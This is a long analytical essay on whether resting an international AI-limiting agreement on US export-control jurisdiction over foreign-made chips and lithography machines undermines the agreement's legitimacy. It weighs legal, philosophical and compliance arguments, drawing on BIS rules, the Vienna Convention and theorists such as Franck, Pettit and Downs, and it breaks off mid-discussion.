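# Does resting an AI agreement on US control of the chip supply chain undermine its legitimacy?

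## How US export law reaches foreign-made chips, and how an AI agreement could rest on it

An international agreement to limit dangerous AI would be a treaty, or a looser arrangement among governments, that restricts how states and companies build or use the most capable AI systems. No such agreement is in force, but researchers and campaigners have proposed several. Many of these proposals rely on the fact that training a leading AI system takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few firms can make those chips or the machines needed to produce them. A state that refused to join, or joined and cheated, might be unable to buy the hardware.

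Most of the firms in question are not American. For the threat to work, ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, TSMC in Taiwan, and Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea would all have to turn away customers. Their own governments could order them to do so, and so could the United States, because it claims authority under its export law over many goods that foreign firms make abroad with American technology. Should an AI agreement wait for these four governments to consent, or may it rely on US law instead? Critics say that an agreement built on US law would be an instrument of American dominance, and that China and much of the developing world would reject it. Defenders answer that states have little reason to keep an agreement that nobody can enforce.

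### Who controls the steps

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain controlled by so few firms or states that they can stop production elsewhere by withholding it. Making an AI chip involves several. Companies such as Nvidia design the circuits with software that comes almost entirely from two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, and the German-owned Siemens EDA. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, then prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. TSMC does most of this work for advanced chips, with Samsung well behind. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that feed it data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron make almost all of this memory.

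The supply chain is narrowest at lithography, the step that prints a chip's circuits. According to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, ASML makes every extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine in the world. These machines print the finest features, contain over 100,000 parts and cost $150 million to $400 million each. The Dutch government has barred their export to China since 2019. ASML also ships about 90 percent of immersion machines, an older kind that shines deep ultraviolet light through a layer of water. A foundry can use an immersion machine to print much finer features than it was designed for by exposing the same layer of a chip two to four times. China's largest foundry, SMIC, was selling fairly advanced chips made this way in 2022. The US and its allies therefore still argue over China's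 access to immersion machines.

US companies do not control all of these steps, but their products are used in nearly all of them. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA sell etching, coating and inspection machines to foundries around the world, and Cymer, a Californian company, makes light sources for ASML's lithography machines. US export law reaches foreign firms through inputs like these.

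### One Dutch machine

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the rules on exports of goods with both civil and military uses. *Part 734* of these rules sets their scope, which includes everything inside the United States and every item of US origin, wherever it is. An immersion lithography machine that ASML assembles in the Netherlands falls into neither category, but US law can still reach it by two routes.

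Under one rule, known as the de minimis rule, US export law covers a foreign-made machine when controlled American parts and software make up more than a set share of its value. That share is 25 percent for most destinations, including China, and 10 percent for a few embargoed states such as Iran and North Korea. Suppose ASML sells a machine for $60 million, roughly what the American Enterprise Institute's figures imply for an immersion model, and $9 million of this is controlled American content. That is 15 percent, so under the ordinary test ASML could ship the machine to Shanghai without US permission, but not to Tehran.

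BIS has abolished the threshold for American content for the chipmaking machines that matter most to it. If a machine on a specified list contains a US-origin chip and is going to China or another country under a US arms embargo, US export law applies however little American content the machine has.

The other route, the foreign direct product rule, applies US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment, even if the goods have no American content. *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law* (Voetelink, 2023) traces the rule to a 1959 Cold War measure covering sensitive goods made with sensitive American technology. BIS first aimed the rule at a single company, Huawei, in 2020, and at whole countries, Russia and Belarus, in 2022. Voetelink, a Dutch legal scholar, thinks it is lawful in principle but describes its basis as "the thinnest nexus with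 the US imaginable".

A version for chipmaking machines arrived with BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It has a product test and a destination test. A listed machine meets the product test in any of three ways:

- it is the direct product of specified American technology or software;
- the plant that built it, or an essential piece of equipment in that plant, is itself a product of such technology or software;
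- it contains a component, for instance a chip, that came out of a plant of that kind.

The last of these is very broad. Lithography machines contain many chips, and BIS concluded from supply-chain data that American tools are so common in chip factories that an exporter should presume any chip was made on a line with at least one. An ordinary controller chip can therefore bring a Dutch machine under US law. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, says the rule treats effectively all the world's chips as American. The destination test is simpler. ASML meets this test if it knows, or has reason to know, that the machine is bound for China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

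Under these tests ASML would need an American licence, but BIS wrote in an exemption. The licence requirement does not apply when a firm ships from a country on a list of favoured partners, or from any country with equivalent controls, unless the firm is ultimately Chinese or from another embargoed state. The list included the Netherlands and Japan from the start but left out Taiwan and South Korea. Similarly, the zero threshold does not apply to some older immersion machines if the exporting country has put them on its own control list. The Dutch government extended its licensing to more immersion machines in September 2024.

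So the Dutch government, rather than the US government, now decides whether this machine goes to China. But the exemption is part of a US regulation, and BIS can delete it without asking the Dutch. The American Enterprise Institute recommends deleting it "as a last resort" if diplomacy fails. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would give allies a timetable for matching US controls before the US acted alone.

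### One Taiwanese chip

An AI processor from a TSMC factory in Taiwan may contain no American parts, in which case the de minimis rule, which depends on American content, does not cover it. The foreign direct product rule still does. The version for advanced computing chips, which BIS added in October 2022, covers a chip above set performance levels if its maker used specified American technology, software or equipment. Equipment counts if it is a "major component" of the plant, which BIS defines as any equipment essential to producing the item, including testing equipment. TSMC's advanced production lines could not run without American equipment of this kind.

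At first the rule applied only if the chip, or a product containing it, was going to China, or if a company headquartered in China had designed it. BIS extended the rule to all destinations in January 2025 and kept that change in the rule it issued in November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) notes. A TSMC-made AI chip on its way to a buyer in Japan is therefore subject to American export rules. This gives BIS jurisdiction over the chip, but separate requirements, which depend on the destination, buyer and use, determine whether the seller must apply for a licence.

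BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, changed those requirements. Since 19 November, a seller has needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre in Malaysia, because BIS considers Malaysia, along with Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, too likely to be a route for chips into China. If the data centre belongs to a company headquartered in the United States, a reporting requirement replaces the licence requirement. Wherever the data centre is, the seller needs a licence if it knows that the operator will rent Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model.

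TSMC, a Taiwanese company, also has to screen its own customers earlier in the process on behalf of BIS, an American agency. Under BIS's January 2025 rules, a foundry must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre model unless certain checks on the designer or the chip show otherwise. The November rule leaves designers in some countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

The law also requires a licence rather than banning exports outright, so Washington can loosen its controls as well as tighten them. Terms published in the Federal Register (2026) in January allow some advanced chips to go to China if, among other conditions, shipments of a product there are no more than half of its sales to users in the United States.

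### Why a foreign firm obeys

American officials can punish violations of export law abroad, starting with fines, although they cannot raid a factory in Taiwan. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a company faces civil penalties of up to $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Selling one $60 million machine without a required licence could therefore bring a fine of $120 million. Wilful violations are crimes that carry up to 20 years in prison. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei hard drives that it had made abroad but that the foreign direct product rule covered.

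For a foreign company, being cut off from American goods is worse than being fined. BIS can put the company on its Entity List, which bars others from supplying it with goods under US jurisdiction unless they have a licence, or it can deny the company American goods altogether. The Commerce Department imposed a full ban on ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, in April 2018 after finding that the company had lied about disciplining staff over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. Within a month ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. It got its supplies back that July after paying $1 billion and placing another $400 million in escrow. ASML would be in similar trouble without Cymer's light sources, as would TSMC without spare parts for its American machines, and no single Chinese order is worth that risk.

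In the November 2026 rule, BIS extends its threat from companies to governments. It says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", and that possible consequences include import restrictions and new licence requirements on advanced chips.

*Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, gave the general pattern its name. It argues that much of the traffic in global networks of finance, information and production runs through a few hubs, and that a state with authority over a hub can exploit it in two ways. The state can watch what passes through (the panopticon effect) and shut others out (the chokepoint effect). One of the article's main cases is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, which disconnected Iranian banks in 2012. SWIFT is a Belgian company, and the legal order came from the European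 Union, under heavy pressure from Washington. With chips, the foreign direct product rule would let the US give the order itself, even though the hubs are in the Netherlands and Taiwan. The rule also provides some of the panopticon effect, because BIS learns from licence applications and customer checks who is buying what.

### Turning the rule to an AI agreement

These export controls could enforce an AI agreement with little change. The 2018 Act already permits controls that significantly further US foreign policy, and controls enforcing an agreement the US had joined would presumably qualify. The November rule lets the Commerce Secretary, after consulting other officials, add countries to the list of those that need a licence for advanced chips. If a state refused to accept inspectors at its largest data centres, BIS could add it to the list and refuse the licence applications, and TSMC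 would stop shipping. This would not require a vote in Taiwan or the Netherlands, and BIS could do it quickly, since the 2024 and 2026 rules both took effect before the public comment period ended.

A treaty, by contrast, binds a state only through that state's own act, which for major treaties is usually ratification. The government signs the text, the legislature approves it as the constitution requires, and the government then formally declares that the state accepts it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 codifies the rule that a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without that state's consent. An AI agreement enforced through US export law would not formally break this rule. If the Netherlands stayed out, the agreement would place no duty on the Dutch state, but an American statute would still bind ASML, and the effect on Dutch exports would be much the same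 as if the Netherlands had joined.

An allied supplier state can consent to export restrictions by adopting matching controls in its own law, without ratifying a treaty. This matters for Taiwan, which would struggle to join a treaty because most states do not recognise it. CSIS finds that American allies have nothing comparable to the foreign direct product rule but can generally put chips and chipmaking machines on their national control lists. The Netherlands did so in 2023 under an EU regulation that lets members act alone for reasons of public security, and Japan did so for 23 types of equipment under a 1949 trade law. So when allies lag behind Washington, the cause is often a lack of will or enforcement staff, not only a lack of legal power. Allies can also work through the Wassenaar Arrangement, the 42-member group that keeps a common list of sensitive goods, but this is slower because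 it needs consensus among members that include Russia, and adding an item can take up to three years.

BIS exempts countries with equivalent controls, which makes it harder to say whether those countries consented. A government that adopts controls so that its firms escape American ones makes its own decision, but it does so knowing that its firms would face controls either way.

Whether any of this damages an agreement's legitimacy depends on what legitimacy means. Normative legitimacy is an institution's right to make and enforce rules, judged by moral or legal standards. Perceived legitimacy is the belief among states or publics that it has that right. An agreement can have one without the other. It might treat every state fairly and still look like an American project from Jakarta, or it might have wide support but rest on terms that nobody could justify to the states that lose by it.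 An argument about the Netherlands' right to decide its own exports concerns normative legitimacy, while a prediction that China will refuse to sign concerns perceived legitimacy and can be tested with evidence about how governments behave.

### Two agreements and three complaints

The same export rule could serve two different agreements. In a US-led agreement, the United States and its partners would set limits on AI and deny chips to outsiders, including China. This is closer to present policy, since BIS already describes its controls as a way to hold back China's chip industry and armed forces. In a jointly led agreement, the United States and China would set the limits together and deny chips to other states that refused to join or comply. China would then have to withhold its own chips as well, because a state cut off from TSMC would turn to Huawei. China's output is small compared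 with that of the US-led supply chain, but Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 AI processors in 2025.

Three groups of states have reason to object, each on different grounds. The first group is the suppliers that would be compelled to comply, namely the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. They may well share the agreement's aims, but they would object that another government was deciding what their companies sell, and that their companies would lose revenue as a result. ASML's sales to China came to nearly $12 billion in 2024, more than a third of its revenue. Joint leadership by Washington and Beijing would not resolve this objection, because ASML would still be restricted under American law. The objection would lose most of its force if the suppliers ratified the agreement or freely adopted the same controls.

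China is the main targeted rival, at least under a US-led agreement. It would object even if every supplier consented, because a competitor would judge whether it was complying and would gain commercially and militarily from finding that it was not. Beijing could cite American policy documents in support. The American Enterprise Institute, for example, presents its proposals as a way "to protect American leadership in AI chip production". Under an agreement led jointly by the US and China, China would be one of the enforcers, and the same objection would come from whichever states the two powers chose to exclude.

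The dependent buyers neither make advanced chips nor write the rules on them. Most are in the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, whose interests in AI differ widely. Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil came under a licence requirement this November because of what others might do with chips that passed through their territory. The requirement applies to local data centres there but not to American-owned ones. The problem for these countries is that they had no part in setting the conditions on their access to chips. A jointly led agreement could leave them worse off than a US-led one, since a buyer that the US refuses can still try China.

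## The case that coercion undermines the agreement's legitimacy

Critics of an AI agreement that rests on US export law usually make two claims together. One is that the United States has no right to enforce an agreement this way, and the other is that governments will respond by staying out. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. The states that the export rules affect have not freely consented to them. (Empirical, though it depends on what counts as free consent.)
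2. The United States alone interprets the rules, enforces them and decides whom to exempt. (Empirical.)
3. No state has a right to such power over others who neither consented to it nor have any means of controlling it, so an agreement that depends on it lacks normative legitimacy, at least in part. (Moral.)
4. Other governments and their publics will see the agreement as an instrument of American dominance. (Empirical.)
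5. States that see it this way will be less willing to join, and fewer will. (Empirical.)

The moral conclusion would hold even if every state signed, and a negotiator who thought Washington was entirely within its rights would still have reason to consider the prediction about participation.

### What consent is worth

The traditional view in international law supports the critics. Thomas Franck, in *Fairness in International Law and Institutions* (1995), lists among the international system's working principles that states are sovereign and equal, and that only their own consent can restrict their sovereignty. He accepts that some ground rules bind every state in the international community, whether or not it has specifically agreed to them. One is the duty to keep treaties, which cannot itself rest on consent because consenting to a treaty binds a state only if that duty already exists.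 An American licence requirement for Dutch lithography machines is not a ground rule of this kind.

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, think the traditional view gives consent too much weight. They argue that a government that abuses its own people has no legitimacy to pass on, so its consent cannot make an institution legitimate. Requiring every state's consent would also give tyrannies a veto. Some people defend the requirement because it protects weak states from strong ones, but Buchanan and Keohane answer that weak states have more to fear from what powerful states do outside institutions than within them. That answer is a good defence of a treaty body with rules and votes, but a poor one of US export law, because there a powerful state is acting outside any institution.

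Buchanan and Keohane instead ask for the ongoing consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights. They presume an institution is illegitimate without that consent, although the presumption can be rebutted. For example, a body set up to restrain unjust wars would not lose legitimacy because a democracy fighting one objected. The Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea are all democracies, so by this standard overriding them is a more serious fault than proceeding without China. Brazil and Indonesia also elect their governments, so their objections as chip buyers would count too.

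Consent must also be reasonably voluntary. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that a weak democracy freely joins the World Trade Organization (WTO), given what it would lose by staying out. The same doubt applies to the supplier states that have adopted matching controls, since nobody can tell what they would have done without the threat of American controls.

A defender might argue instead that the companies consented. TSMC chose to fill its factories with American machines and knew that American law came with them. This argument is strong for goods that US firms sell directly, because a buyer has no general right to American products. It is weaker for a chip made in Taiwan or a machine made in the Netherlands, where the US is ordering someone else not to sell. A company also cannot consent on behalf of its government, and the terms have changed since many of the purchases. Teter, in *Out of Control*,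 a 2026 comment in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, points out that buyers of American technology can face new restrictions on it years after delivery.

### Power that Washington need not use

The complaint about American discretion applies even if Washington behaves well. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. In his account, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will and the other cannot control the interference. His best-known example is a slave with a kind master. Even if the master never gives a harsh order, the slave still depends on his permission. Pettit applies the idea to relations between states as well as between people.

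The Dutch position under current US rules is somewhat like this, because BIS can at any time delete the exemption for machines shipped from the Netherlands. On Pettit's account, the exemption removes the interference but not the domination. The remedy is to give the Dutch control over the rule, which need not mean loosening it. If a body in which the Netherlands had an effective vote imposed the same restriction on ASML, the Dutch would have much less to complain about.

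Pettit holds that only states that represent their people can claim freedom from domination by other states, which would exclude China. *The Domination of States* (2016) challenges that limit. One reason to doubt it is that export controls also affect people who did not choose their government. A Chinese researcher with little say over decisions in Beijing has none over decisions in Washington. Joint leadership by the US and China would still leave other countries, such as Indonesia, dependent on the discretion of those two governments.

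Washington has already eased export controls in return for a trade concession. In late 2025 BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which Teter says brought in tens of thousands of firms. It then suspended the extension for a year in a deal in which China eased its own limits on rare-earth exports. If Washington did the same under an AI agreement, a state that had refused inspectors could regain access to chips by offering a trade concession, an option unavailable to states with nothing to offer.

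Buchanan and Keohane propose a test of legitimacy that they call institutional integrity. An institution fails it if its actions repeatedly and grossly depart from the procedures and goals it professes. One of their examples is the International Monetary Fund, which in the 1990s relaxed enforcement of its own lending standards for countries with rich and powerful patrons. Because the test concerns conduct over time, a new agreement would not fail it immediately. But if one member can suspend the agreement's sanctions for its own reasons, the agreement has no safeguard against failing the test later.

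American officials could answer that BIS is more accountable than most international bodies. It publishes its rules with reasons, invites comments and reports to an elected government. Buchanan and Keohane favor some of this, suggesting that global institutions borrow the notice-and-comment procedures of domestic administrative law. However, BIS put its 2024 and 2026 chip rules into effect before the comment period ended. Buchanan and Keohane also ask to whom an institution answers. They note that the World Bank has long been highly accountable to its biggest donors, but that this does little for the people its projects affect. BIS answers to American officials and voters in much the same way.

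Vague wording also gives Washington more discretion. Franck names four properties that make a rule seem legitimate: determinacy, or clear meaning; symbolic validation, the formalities that signal authority; coherence, which includes treating like cases alike; and adherence, or fit with a wider system of rules about how to make rules. His example of determinacy comes from the law of the sea. A 1958 convention let a state's continental shelf extend as far out as anyone could exploit the seabed, which he thought set no rule at all. The 1982 convention replaced this with limits based on distance and depth. BIS's November 2026 warning to countries that "tolerate evasion" is similarly vague, because a government cannot tell in advance how much uncaught smuggling would count as tolerating it. Coherence is also a problem, because American-owned data centres in Malaysia face lighter requirements than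 local ones.

### Why a state might obey

Franck thinks that fair process matters in practice as well as morally, because people comply more willingly with a rule if they believe it was made and applied by the right process. International law depends on this willingness more than domestic law does because it has fewer means of compulsion. Hurd, in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), distinguishes three reasons an actor may obey a rule: coercion (it fears punishment), self-interest (it calculates that obeying will benefit it), and legitimacy (it believes the rule ought to be obeyed). He expects most real institutions to combine them.

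Chip denial is hard to classify under Hurd's distinction between coercion and self-interest. By coercion he means superior physical force, and nobody proposes to invade a country that refuses inspectors. A state that joins in order to buy processors appears to act from self-interest. But Hurd separates the two by asking whether the actor ends up worse off than before. A country that joins to get advanced chips it never had access to is better off, while one that bought them freely last year and must now accept inspectors to go on buying is worse off and has more reason to feel coerced.

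Hurd would expect weaker compliance from a state acting under coercion or out of self-interest than from one that believed in the rules. Coerced actors need constant monitoring and tend to break the rule when nobody is watching. They also come to resent the rule, so each use of coercion makes willing compliance less likely the next time. Self-interested actors keep reassessing whether compliance benefits them and leave when they find a better option, which in this case might be a Chinese processor.

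Hurd also considers coercion badly suited to tasks that need initiative from the weaker party, and an AI agreement would involve many such tasks. A government might have to look for unreported data centres at home, or tell other members that one of its companies had broken the limits. A threat to withhold chips can make a government admit inspectors to a site they already know about, but it is much less useful for getting that government to reveal what the inspectors don't know.

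On Hurd's account, however, many relations of authority that people now accept began in coercion, perhaps including every modern liberal democracy. An AI agreement that began under American pressure could therefore still become legitimate if its members came to regard its rules as their own.

Franck opens his discussion of how much process affects what people believe with Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), a study of Americans and their own legal system. Tyler interviewed 1,575 residents of Chicago, and about half of them again a year later. Their view of the police and courts depended more on whether they thought they had been treated fairly than on whether they had got the result they wanted. The study is weak evidence about international politics, since hardly anyone in Chicago disputes that the city should have courts.

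*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports a survey experiment on what makes the public see international organisations as legitimate. Earlier research had relied largely on text analysis or one-off opinion surveys, which cannot separate cause from correlation. The experiment took place in four countries in different parts of the world and covered organisations that deal with the economy, security and climate change. Information about how an organisation made its decisions changed how legitimate people thought it was, and so did information about what it achieved.

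The experiment supports the critics' view that procedure has an effect of its own, but not the stronger claim that good results cannot make up for an unfair process. An agreement that visibly prevented a disaster would probably gain some acceptance even if Washington ran the enforcement. But a disaster that never happens is hard to see, so an AI agreement would have fewer visible results than, say, a vaccination programme. Dellmuth and her co-authors also asked ordinary people about established multilateral organisations, and a foreign ministry judging an American licensing agency may reason quite differently.

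Other evidence suggests that many people would see the agreement as American dominance. Coicaud, in *The Law and Politics of International Legitimacy*, reports that many people outside the West still believe international law serves Western interests first, despite decolonisation and the growth of human rights law. Enforcement by a single Western government would give them no reason to change their minds. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also given them evidence for this belief by describing its chip controls as a way to hold back a rival.

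Coercion would not necessarily reduce the number of states that join. Governments enter institutions they resent when staying out would leave them worse off, as Buchanan and Keohane say of the WTO. Chip denial makes staying out worse, so it could increase the number of members while reducing the number that believe in the agreement, and observers could not tell this from membership figures alone. Hurd makes a similar point about compliance. States may comply out of fear, calculation or conviction, and observers cannot tell which from a high compliance rate. The critics' prediction that fewer states would join is the least secure step in their argument. Whether a state joins depends on its alternatives, which differ greatly between China, which has its own chipmakers, and a country that has none.

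### Whether the controls are lawful

Critics would have a simpler case if extraterritorial controls broke international law. A state normally makes law for its own territory and needs an accepted ground for going further. Voetelink finds that the foreign direct product rule cannot rest on nationality, because machines have no nationality. He thinks it can rest, in theory, on the protective principle, which lets a state regulate what foreigners do abroad if their conduct threatens its security or another vital interest. The standard examples are espionage and counterfeiting the state's currency. He is least comfortable with a few of the newer rules, including the 2022 rules on chips for China, because developing AI is very different from spying or counterfeiting. But he accepts that China's policy of sharing civilian technology with its armed forces gives Washington an argument.

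The reason Washington gives for its export controls matters. In 1982 the US extended its controls on oil and gas equipment for the Soviet Union to goods that foreign firms made abroad, citing foreign policy. The European Community replied that no accepted principle of jurisdiction covered the measure. President Reagan lifted it that November, after the allies reached an agreement on trade with the Soviet Union. Voetelink suspects that this dispute is why later versions of the rule cite national security.

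An AI agreement would face the same test. American law lets BIS control exports for foreign policy reasons, but the protective principle is narrower, so Washington would have to show that a state outside the agreement endangered the United States itself. That claim would be fairly easy to support for a state secretly training a very dangerous system, but hard to believe for a small country with modest data centres that had merely declined to sign.

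Washington's best legal argument for denying chips is that doing so protects American security, but its best political argument is that it protects everyone. The more its lawyers stress American security, the more the agreement will look like coercion for America's benefit, as critics say.

Teter is more critical than Voetelink, but she mainly objects to the versions of the rule tied to the Entity List. These cover almost any product made with American technology, however harmless, if a listed company is to receive it. She suggests that even a French robot vacuum cleaner could be covered. She argues that such rules probably violate international law already, or soon will, because nobody could believe in good faith that all these goods threaten American security. As evidence, she points out that Washington suspended one expansion in return for an economic concession. By contrast, she expects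 international law to defer to rules that name particular dangerous products, even if they apply to many buyers. The rule on advanced computing chips, which an AI agreement would need most, is of this type and is therefore the easiest to defend.

The "good faith" test comes from a 2019 WTO ruling on Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian trade. The panel let each state define its essential security interests but said states could not relabel trade interests as security interests. No outside court is likely to apply this test to the United States. Washington withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction after Nicaragua sued it in the 1980s. It has also blocked appointments to the WTO's appeal body, so a state that loses a WTO case can suspend the ruling indefinitely by appealing. Teter thinks challenges in American courts are unlikely to succeed.

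Washington might also deny a state chips to make it sign, which raises a separate problem under the law of treaties. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if one side obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the United Nations Charter. At the drafting conference, nineteen states, most of them developing countries, proposed that "force" should include economic and political pressure. Western governments objected that this would put too many treaties in doubt. The sponsors withdrew the amendment, and the conference instead adopted a declaration condemning military, political and economic coercion in the making of treaties. The declaration is not part of the convention and does not make any treaty void. So if Washington cut off chips to Indonesia until Indonesia ratified an AI agreement, the ratification would very probably be valid.

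Lawfulness does not settle whether the agreement would be legitimate. Thomas (2013) distinguishes legal legitimacy from moral and social legitimacy, and complains that writers on international law often fail to keep them apart. Economic pressure remains a lawful way to obtain a treaty under Article 52 partly because the states best able to apply it opposed a ban, so its lawfulness will not reassure someone who objects to unequal power. Equally, a court ruling that one version of the foreign direct product rule was unlawful would not prove that withholding chips was morally wrong.

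### Unequal treaties and grim alternatives

Defenders can reply that almost no treaty meets the critics' standard. Victors have dictated peace treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons while the other members promise never to acquire them. Buchanan and Keohane cite research on the trade talks that created the WTO and note that poor countries' consent was largely nominal because their alternatives were so bad. Most governments still treat such agreements as binding.

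The comparison with other treaties shows that unequal bargaining does not by itself destroy legitimacy. But a weak state that signs even a lopsided treaty knows what it has agreed to, and the strong state cannot rewrite the text alone. Export rules lack that protection because the US Bureau of Industry and Security can change them unilaterally, and often has. The comparison is therefore a better defense of an agreement that merely began with American pressure than of one whose enforcement terms the US could change every year.

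A bolder version of the reply appeals to results. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that international law can have some legitimacy on instrumental grounds, even if it is neither democratic nor agreed to under free and fair conditions. If advanced AI could kill very large numbers of people, preventing this would be among the most valuable results an institution could achieve. A state that refused to take part would endanger other countries' citizens as well as its own, and its right to govern itself does not obviously include a right to endanger people elsewhere.

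The argument is serious, but it justifies less than it first appears to. Under a test proposed by the philosopher Joseph Raz, people should accept an authority if they would act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by relying on their own judgement. Malaysia has good reason to avoid an AI catastrophe, so if American agencies know more about which training runs are dangerous, it might do well to follow their limits. But the test gives Malaysia no reason to accept their views on who should own its data centres or how far Chinese industry should be allowed to develop. On this basis, American authority would cover only the catastrophic risk.

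Being justified in stopping someone is also different from having a right to rule them. A passer-by may be justified in taking a drunk driver's keys, but that doesn't give the passer-by authority to decide who can drive. Buchanan and Keohane make a similar distinction in their definition of legitimacy. An institution must be justified in what it does, and those subject to its rules must also have a reason to respect them whether or not they agree with each one. A real emergency could justify Washington in stopping a particular shipment, but it would not give other governments a reason to accept whatever BIS decided next.

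Buchanan and Keohane accept that an institution falling short of one or two of their substantive standards, such as integrity, may still be legitimate if no feasible alternative exists, the situation without it would be "sufficiently grim", and there is reason to believe it has the means and the political will to correct its faults. How grim the situation would be without an AI agreement depends on how dangerous AI turns out to be, and experts disagree widely about that. If the worst forecasts are right, an American regime with obvious faults could qualify for a time.

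The exception would be hard to sustain for a regime that remained under one state's control. That control is the regime's main fault, and only Washington could correct it. A firm commitment to let the export controls lapse on a set date unless the supplier states had adopted them would be some evidence that Washington was willing to do so. A promise to consult allies would not, because Washington could consult them and go ahead anyway. The exception also fails if a workable alternative exists. If the Netherlands and Japan would agree to the same controls within a few months, and the danger could wait that long, the emergency would give Washington no reason to impose them first.

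## The case that supply-chain leverage makes compliance credible

Defenders of US leverage imagine a government that has signed an agreement not to train AI systems above a certain size, but suspects that a rival is secretly doing so. If its promise is the only thing stopping it from doing the same, they argue, it will probably break that promise just when keeping it matters most.

An agreement that really limited dangerous AI would require governments to give up something of great commercial and military value. The temptation to cheat would be strong, and only a heavy penalty would outweigh it. Bombing a data centre would be a heavy enough penalty, but few governments would risk a war over a suspected breach. Refusing to sell chips kills nobody, and sellers can resume once the state complies. A state that cannot replace its chips will also fall behind in the technology it cheated to obtain.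 The US can cut off chip sales now under its existing export law. If the agreement had to wait for the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea to ratify, each of them could block it, and a state that planned to cheat could use the delay to stockpile chips.

### Whether states need the threat

Many treaty scholars doubt that states need a threat to make them comply. What critics call the managerial school treats a broken commitment as a problem for the parties to solve together rather than an offence to punish. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states generally tend to keep their agreements, though they accept that nobody can measure how often. One reason is that officials have little time to reconsider whether each commitment is worth keeping, so they follow the existing rule, and anyone who wants to break it openly has to win the argument inside the bureaucracy.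 Another is that governments shape treaties to suit their interests during negotiations and can refuse to sign those that don't. This second reason is much weaker for a state that signed because Washington was threatening its chip supply.

When states break commitments, Chayes and Chayes blame deliberate cheating less often than unclear wording, a government too weak to carry out its promises, or social and economic changes beyond its control. They favour better dispute settlement, technical and financial help, and openness about what each party is doing. They regard sanctions as costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, a reply to the managerial school, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) quote another of the pair's objections to sanctions. Because only major powers can impose them on their own, "their legitimacy as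 a device for treaty enforcement is deeply suspect".

Downs and his co-authors agree that compliance is generally high, but they think this proves little, because governments choose which treaties to make and may mostly choose ones they would have little reason to break. They imagine a school district that cuts its orchestras' rehearsals by 75 percent. A school board member hears equally few mistakes at concerts there and in a neighbouring district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals make no difference. She has not noticed that her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

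Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two states start with tariffs of 100 percent. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more in the short run by cheating while the other cuts. If one cheats, the other suspends the agreement for a time. A two-period suspension is enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent. Even if a single breach ends cooperation for good, the states can sustain a cut of at most about 37 percent. As the cut deepens, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so deeper agreements need heavier punishments.

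The cheater has to lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained by cheating. The punishment need not match the harm done to the other side, and Downs and colleagues say of its size that "fairness and justice must take a back seat to the correct disincentive". Their theory doesn't specify who should impose it. The threat can come from an international body, from domestic courts or from one country acting alone, as when the US enforced fishery and wildlife agreements through its own laws. So the theory supports penalties for breaking an AI agreement, but it doesn't show that Washington should impose them.

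The historical evidence partly supports the view that more demanding agreements need stronger enforcement. SALT II, a 1979 arms agreement between the US and the Soviet Union, had little enforcement, but it also required little of either side, since it would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent. Trade rules became more demanding in the 1990s, and their enforcement grew stronger at the same time. Under the old system, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, but in the new WTO a ruling took effect unless every member rejected it.

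Some cases, such as the 1991 START agreement, fit the theory less well. START cut warheads on long-range nuclear weapons by about 40 percent with no provision for punishing a breach. Downs and colleagues respond that the collapse of the Soviet Union had changed what Moscow would have done anyway, so the treaty may have required less change than it appeared to. That may be true, but the theory is hard to refute if its exceptions can be reclassified this way.

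Their best example of deliberate cheating comes from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. The treaty never defined "naval base", and such vague wording caused some of the trouble, but it doesn't explain why Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent larger than announced, or why two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000. The US failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding to those it knew about or suspected.

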